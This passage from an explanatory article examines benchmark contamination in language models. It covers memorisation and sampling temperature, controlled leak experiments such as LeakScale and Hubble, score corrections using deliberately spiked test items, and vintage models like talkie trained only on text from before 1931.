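A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one.

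Suppose a model has memorised a solution and gives each correct token a probability of 0.994. At temperature 0, it recites the whole solution. At temperature 1, its chance of reciting 100 tokens without an error is 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 55%, and for 400 tokens it is 9%. In the experiment, with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 similarly cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400.

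In practice, the probabilities change along the way, because each correct token makes a memorised solution easier to continue. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as roughly E + A × t^(−α), with values fitted separately for each model. The chance of reciting T tokens is then about

P(T) = exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)].

The chance falls exponentially with length if E is well above zero, but levels off if E is close to zero and α is greater than 1. For example, with E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 1.5, it never drops below 37%, however long the solution is. The chance levelled off only for heavily exposed models.

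Scores barely changed up to a temperature of about 0.56. At temperature 1, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in the heavily exposed models, but only by a factor of about 2 in those trained on 10 copies or fewer. The team suggests testing models at several temperatures to reveal contamination. This may not work for capable models, because a strong model can recover from an odd word and reason its way to the answer, even if it has also memorised the solution. The small models in this experiment had no other way to solve a problem once they departed from the memorised solution.

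### LeakScale

Singh designed LeakScale, published in September 2026, so that a model could not work out the answers by reasoning. The experiment has 2,048 task families, half of them database queries and half short Python programs. Each family has a meaningless key and four possible values. A Python task might ask for the records above a certain limit and offer the values 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private list links each key to its correct value, and the task contains no clue to which value is correct.

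The model only chooses a value. Software inserts that value into a prepared program and checks the program's output on hidden data. Before using a family, Singh ran all four programs to confirm that exactly one passed every check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

To control exposure, Singh trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. For each model and task type, Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half the families and another on the answers to the other half. Every family therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not.

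Singh balanced the halves by type of task and position of the correct answer, but does not describe the assignment as random. Random assignment matters less in this design than in Hubble. If one half is easier, it is easier for both adapters, and the difference cancels out. If one adapter is better at everything, its advantage raises the estimated effect for one half and lowers it by the same amount for the other.

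The table gives the results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Adapter strength is the factor by which Singh scaled the adapter's changes to the model, where 1 is full strength.

| Model and task | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain on paraphrases | Adapter strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 | 0.31 |
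| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 | 0.44 |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 | 0.28 |

Exposure clearly caused these gains, but Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Singh argues that the differences between rows show that a leak's effect depends on the model and the benchmark, although the differences may instead come from the settings. Both models gained more with the stronger adapter, and Gemma's temperature was 1.8 for queries but 0.7 for Python.

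The size of the gains does not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because accuracy on unexposed items is 25% by design. The largest gain is what one would expect if the model recalled 14% of the leaked answers and guessed the rest. If it recalled the same share on a test where it would have scored 80% anyway, it would gain only about 3 points, because it could already work out most of the recalled answers. With the adapters at full strength, recall might have been much higher.

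### Why paraphrased leaks had different effects

Paraphrasing eliminated the gains in Hubble but not in LeakScale. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained two further models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, replacing each copy of an MMLU question with a different paraphrase written by another language model. Both models did no better than guessing on the original questions.

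One obvious difference between LeakScale and Hubble is the amount of exposure. LeakScale trained its adapters on each answer 32 times in each of two formats, during a short fine-tuning run with no other training afterwards. These examples made up 8% to 19% of each adapter's training set. Hubble scattered its paraphrases through pretraining, and all its inserted text together made up less than a thousandth of the corpus.

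The leaks in LeakScale and Hubble also contained different information. In LeakScale, the key that identified the answer was the same in every version of a task. One of the two training formats left out the task and gave only the key and the four values, so the adapter could learn the link between them without relying on the task's wording. MMLU questions have no such key, and Hubble's paraphrases changed the wording each time.

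Hubble's biographies suggest that a constant label matters. The team also inserted paraphrases of these, but kept each person's name and details the same. Given all of a person's other details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases picked out the missing one up to 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. Models can therefore learn from paraphrases during pretraining.

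Hubble's paraphrase models may also have been too weak for the test. Clean models with the same amount of training scored 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model this poor at multiple-choice questions might have retained the content of a paraphrase but been unable to use it to pick the right letter. Repeating the experiment with 500 billion tokens would be more informative, because the larger clean model scored 53.9% after that much training.

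More capable models can benefit from paraphrases of ordinary test questions, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues had already shown by fine-tuning a model on reworded test items. *soft contamination* reports gains of up to 22 points from training on texts that match test items in meaning but not in wording. It also found such texts in Olmo 3's training corpus for 76% of the CodeForces programming test and for all of MBPP. Hubble's result is therefore weak evidence that paraphrased leaks are harmless, especially when they occur late in training.

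### Correcting a score with deliberate leaks

Developers could use random assignment to correct the scores of the models they release. In May 2026, Wei, Li and colleagues proposed that developers "spike" their training data by deliberately inserting some test items a known number of times and keeping others out. The developer then knows what a memorised item looks like in that particular model, and can use this to judge items that may have leaked by accident.

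The correction needs two estimates for each item i. The first, mᵢ, is the probability that the item leaked. The developer runs a membership inference method on the spiked and withheld items, then fits a two-parameter curve that converts the method's score into this probability. The second, cᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. The team estimated cᵢ from the confidence of another model, Qwen3 8B, in the correct answer, adjusted to match Hubble's results on clean items.

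Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered item i correctly and 0 if not. One way to correct the score is to discard suspect items, or more exactly to give them less weight:

corrected score = Σ (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ).

The combined method keeps every item but replaces part of the observed result with the prediction:

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ].

If a question has a 90% chance of having leaked, and the model would have had a 30% chance of answering it correctly without the leak, a correct answer counts as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 instead of 1.

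The advantage of the second formula is clearest when the leaked items are unusually hard. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 items had leaked and the model answered 420 of the 700 clean ones correctly, so discarding the leaked items gives 60% however hard they are. If the model would have answered only 20% of the leaked items correctly without the leak, the true score is 48%. The combined method gives the same score, (300 × 0.2 + 420) / 1,000, provided both estimates are right.

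To test this with imperfect estimates, the team used half of Hubble's test items, about 4,000, for calibration and drew the simulated tests from the other half. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points, relative to the clean model's score on the same questions. "Predictions only" averages the cᵢ values without using the exposed model's answers.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Discarding suspects | Predictions only | Combined |
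|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The combined method beat discarding whenever the leak was substantial and the leaked questions were not mainly easy. With one copy, the score was barely inflated and the detector could hardly find the leak, so leaving the score alone worked about as well as any correction. With easy questions, both corrections made the score less accurate. The model would have answered those questions correctly anyway, but Qwen's predictions were too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. The high predictions for hard questions also explain why the combined method still had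 an error of 15.4 points in the hard case.

Discarding did badly even in some cases where leaks were random, so the clean questions were a fair sample of the test. On PopQA, its error was 18.2 points at the highest doses, compared with 24.0 for no correction, although the detector ranked almost every leaked question above the clean ones. This is probably because the fitted curve also has to cover questions with one copy, which look much like clean ones, and so may give heavily leaked questions too low a probability. The combined method halved discarding's error to 9.1 points, and using predictions alone reduced it to 1.4.

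Discarding needs only about ten spiked items to fit the curve, while the predictions need several hundred to become as useful. The developer does not always have to spike the benchmark itself. After heavy leaks, a detector calibrated on Wikipedia passages left an error of 5.5 points on MMLU, compared with 4.7 for one calibrated on MMLU. The Wikipedia detector was less reliable for lighter leaks. With 16 copies, its error was 6.9 points, slightly worse than with no correction.

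The simulated problem is easier than the real one in two respects. First, for the clean questions, the team used the clean model's answers instead of the exposed model's, which removed the chance differences between training runs. Second, all the leaks were exact copies, the easiest kind to detect. A detector calibrated on exact copies might assign a low probability to a question that leaked as a paraphrase or a translation, and the correction would then leave most of the inflation in place.

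## Models trained only on old text

Random assignment controls a model's exposure one test item at a time, but a developer can rule out exposure to a whole subject by training a model only on text written before the subject existed. Dated tests such as LiveCodeBench use material newer than an existing model's training data, whereas a researcher using old text starts with the test and trains a model on a corpus that ends decades earlier.

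A model whose corpus ends in 1930 should have had no exposure to a programming exercise from 2021, a paraphrase or translation of it, a forum thread about it, or any other program in the same language. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such models "vintage" and describe them as "contamination-free by construction". That is true only if every document is as old as its catalogue date, but some documents are newer.

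### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. Its pretraining corpus has 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The team chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

For comparison, talkie's developers trained a twin model with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a filtered collection of modern web pages. This comparison is much less controlled than the one between Hubble's clean and exposed models, because talkie and its twin differ in almost all of their training text.

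#### Learning Python from examples

The team gave HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, to a series of vintage models trained with increasing amounts of compute and to modern models with the same architecture. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The team counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly with scale. Their only correct solutions were single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example.

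In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", the two functions are

encode(x) = (x + 5) mod 26

decode(y) = (y − 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, which takes the count from "z" back to "a". The letter "x" is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, and the remainder is 2, so "x" becomes "c". Decoding "c" gives 2 − 5 = −3, which is 23 mod 26, or "x" again. talkie copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign to a minus.

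Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. The model is very unlikely to have recalled the solution, but luck is harder to rule out. A model that made this edit in only 3% of its attempts would still have a 95% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. The result would be stronger if the correct edit turned up much more often than equally small wrong ones, such as changing the 5 to a 6. The notation was new to the model, but the idea of decoding was not, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1931.

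Fine-tuning a model on modern material gives up the advantage of training only on old text. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version of talkie trained further on 100,000 records of software agents at work. It solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.5%. A researcher would have to check the fine-tuning data for overlap with the test to interpret even that low score.

### What the gap between the twins measures

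On standard benchmarks, talkie scores lower than its twin on average, although the two score similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests.

Suppose a quarter of a test's questions are anachronistic for the older model, and the twin trained on modern text leads by 30 points on those and 6 points on the rest. The twin's overall lead is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 6 = 12 points. Removing the anachronistic questions halves the lead to 6 points, which is the gap on questions the older model had a chance of answering.

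The remaining gap does not measure memorisation either. The twin may have seen some of the benchmark questions on the web, which would raise its score, but Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and differences in subject matter also cause the gap.

#### Scanning errors

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training text came from physical copies. Most of it was converted using optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text. OCR makes errors, and in a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". In controlled experiments with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary OCR text achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning the OCR text with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

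Scanning errors could therefore explain much of the remaining gap. Researchers could measure how much by training another twin on web text with similar errors added. Newer AI-based transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of an old corpus.

#### Subject and style

On questions about the past, the model trained only on old text is the more accurate of the two base models compared here. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 866 questions, most with answers taken directly from texts of 1831 to 1930. In one version of the test, a model is correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability per token than the alternatives, which are either factually wrong or in the wrong style for the period. The table gives each base model's accuracy in percent.

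| Type of question | talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Passages on a set subject | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

Here, however, talkie may be the contaminated model. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their texts from Institutional Books, a collection of digitised library books, and Levine and colleagues credit the organisation behind it as a source for their corpus. *Chronologic* tested four modern models for memorisation, but not talkie. The four failed to fill in any of the obscure names removed from 60 passages. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that it is too late to keep historical texts secret, and suggest that developers leave specified books out of training instead.

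The style of a test question matters even when its subject is timeless. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed questions with modern topics from HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the prose style of around 1800.

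| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern topics hardly changed the scores, but rewriting the questions cut Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. Qwen's score fell 12 points, but GPT-2 XL's also fell 7, even though OpenAI collected its training text before HellaSwag existed. Unfamiliar prose can therefore cause a sizeable drop without any memorisation of the test, so Qwen's drop doesn't by itself show that it had memorised HellaSwag's original wording. The rewriting may also have changed how hard the questions are, and a modern model's imitation of old prose is only approximate.

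### How later text enters an old corpus

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act. Roosevelt's name alone would be weak evidence of a leak, because he was already governor of New York in 1930 and a model might guess it, but the title of a law that Congress had not yet written is much harder to guess. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had filtered its corpus with a classifier trained to spot anachronistic phrases.

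Newer text often gets into the training data because a library record describes the original work while the scan contains something later. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Journals and other serials cause a similar problem, because a catalogue may date every volume by the year the series began. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a series on mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

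Translations can also be much newer than the original works. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and audited it for later text. After training models on it, Kocur found that it still contained 79 translations recent enough to be in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, which together made up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38% for later text from that source.

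Searching for late dates does not reliably identify modern text. Kocur found 13 scans of modern editions that the archive's date field had not flagged. Dates in the text can also produce false positives. One encyclopedia appeared to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because it described a loan with 60 years to run.

Dating is harder still when the records give no year. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Classical Chinese text from before 1840. Liu initially dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained very little text from after 1644, but some of it was from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with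 the one current in 1840, it predicted the next one, which began in 1851.

Liu then had a language model date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted passages with signs of later origin. The final corpus has 12,262 books. Searching again for the same signs could only confirm that the deletion had worked, so Liu also searched for signs not used in the cleaning. This second search found at least four books probably from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

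### Testing whether the cutoff holds

Researchers can also look for leaks by testing the model. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable their descriptions were under each model, using its loss in bits per byte of text. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. A modern Llama model's loss stayed fairly flat across the centuries, so the later descriptions were probably not much harder to predict in themselves.

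The team looked for specific leaks by asking the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct information not in the question, while the loose one did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of events that passed.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
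|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The figures after the cutoff amount to about nine events for talkie and seven for the fine-tuned TypewriterLM on the loose standard. They give limited reassurance that no later text entered the training data, because the models also failed to recall most of the events they should have known. If TypewriterLM can date and explain only 6% of major events from before 1914, it is unlikely to recall a fact from a single later book included by mistake. Results also vary between runs. Talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run, but no answer about an event after the cutoff met the strict standard in the final run.

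#### Relative surprise in Chinese chronicles

Liu used a chronicle to test Lüshi-1840, the 983-million-parameter model trained on the corrected corpus. The *Qingshi gao*, compiled between 1914 and 1927, describes events year by year from before the cutoff to long after it. The corpus does not include the chronicle but does include many of the court records behind its earlier chapters. For each set of years S, Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B:

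r(S) = (bits per character for Lüshi-1840) / (bits per character for Qwen).

The division corrects for passages that are hard for any model to predict. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a 1.38-fold increase. For four other modern models, the factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

A controlled comparison shows that the training data caused part of this increase. Liu trained two smaller models on the same corpus, but added court records and other books from after the cutoff to one of them, increasing its data by 2.7%. This addition lowered the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' results were within 2% of each other for every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, where the added records began. The test result therefore depends on the years the sources cover. The comparison also suggests that Lüshi-1840's effective boundary is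 closer to 1820 than 1840, because the main court chronicles in its corpus end in 1820.

Such a test can reveal where a model's sources become scarce, but not whether a particular text leaked. A small GPT-2 model trained on the *Qingshi gao* itself still showed a rise after 1840, by a factor of 1.09. Liu concludes that none of the tests would have exposed the late material left in the final corpus. Only the list of reign names had revealed the late text in the first corpus.

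For a test such as HumanEval, searching talkie's corpus for computer code would be more informative than asking the model about history. Talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt does not help it write Python, but it shows that some later documents passed the filter, and a few of those could contain programs. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, said he hoped the developers would release the training data as well as the models.

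### Modern models as teachers

To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's responses and trained it to prefer the better ones, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

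A modern language model that judges a vintage model's answers during training can pass on modern habits without stating any modern facts. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in lists like those on modern websites. Its developers hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose training answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still had some influence, since Claude wrote the first thousand questions for these answers and other language models helped choose which examples to keep.

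The base model is the safer choice for an experiment on memorisation, but it can be hard to get answers from it. The base version of talkie met the strict standard for only 2.9% of events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for the chat version. Most of that difference probably arises because the chat version learned to answer questions, although its later training could also have added some knowledge. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge and inference questions, where the models only had to assign probabilities, the base version scored higher, with 44.0% against the chat version's 25.1%.

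### Larger models

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There was no sign of a release by early December, and none of the vintage models that Liu listed in October is larger than talkie.

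Models with recent cutoffs have more text to learn from. For *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from FineWeb, filtered by date, and saved a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. They report that scale substantially narrows the gap to models trained without a date limit. Their training text avoids scanning errors and covers modern subjects, so these models could be a closer control than talkie for a benchmark released during those years. Researchers could compare versions from just before and just after the benchmark's release, although the later version would also have had more training.
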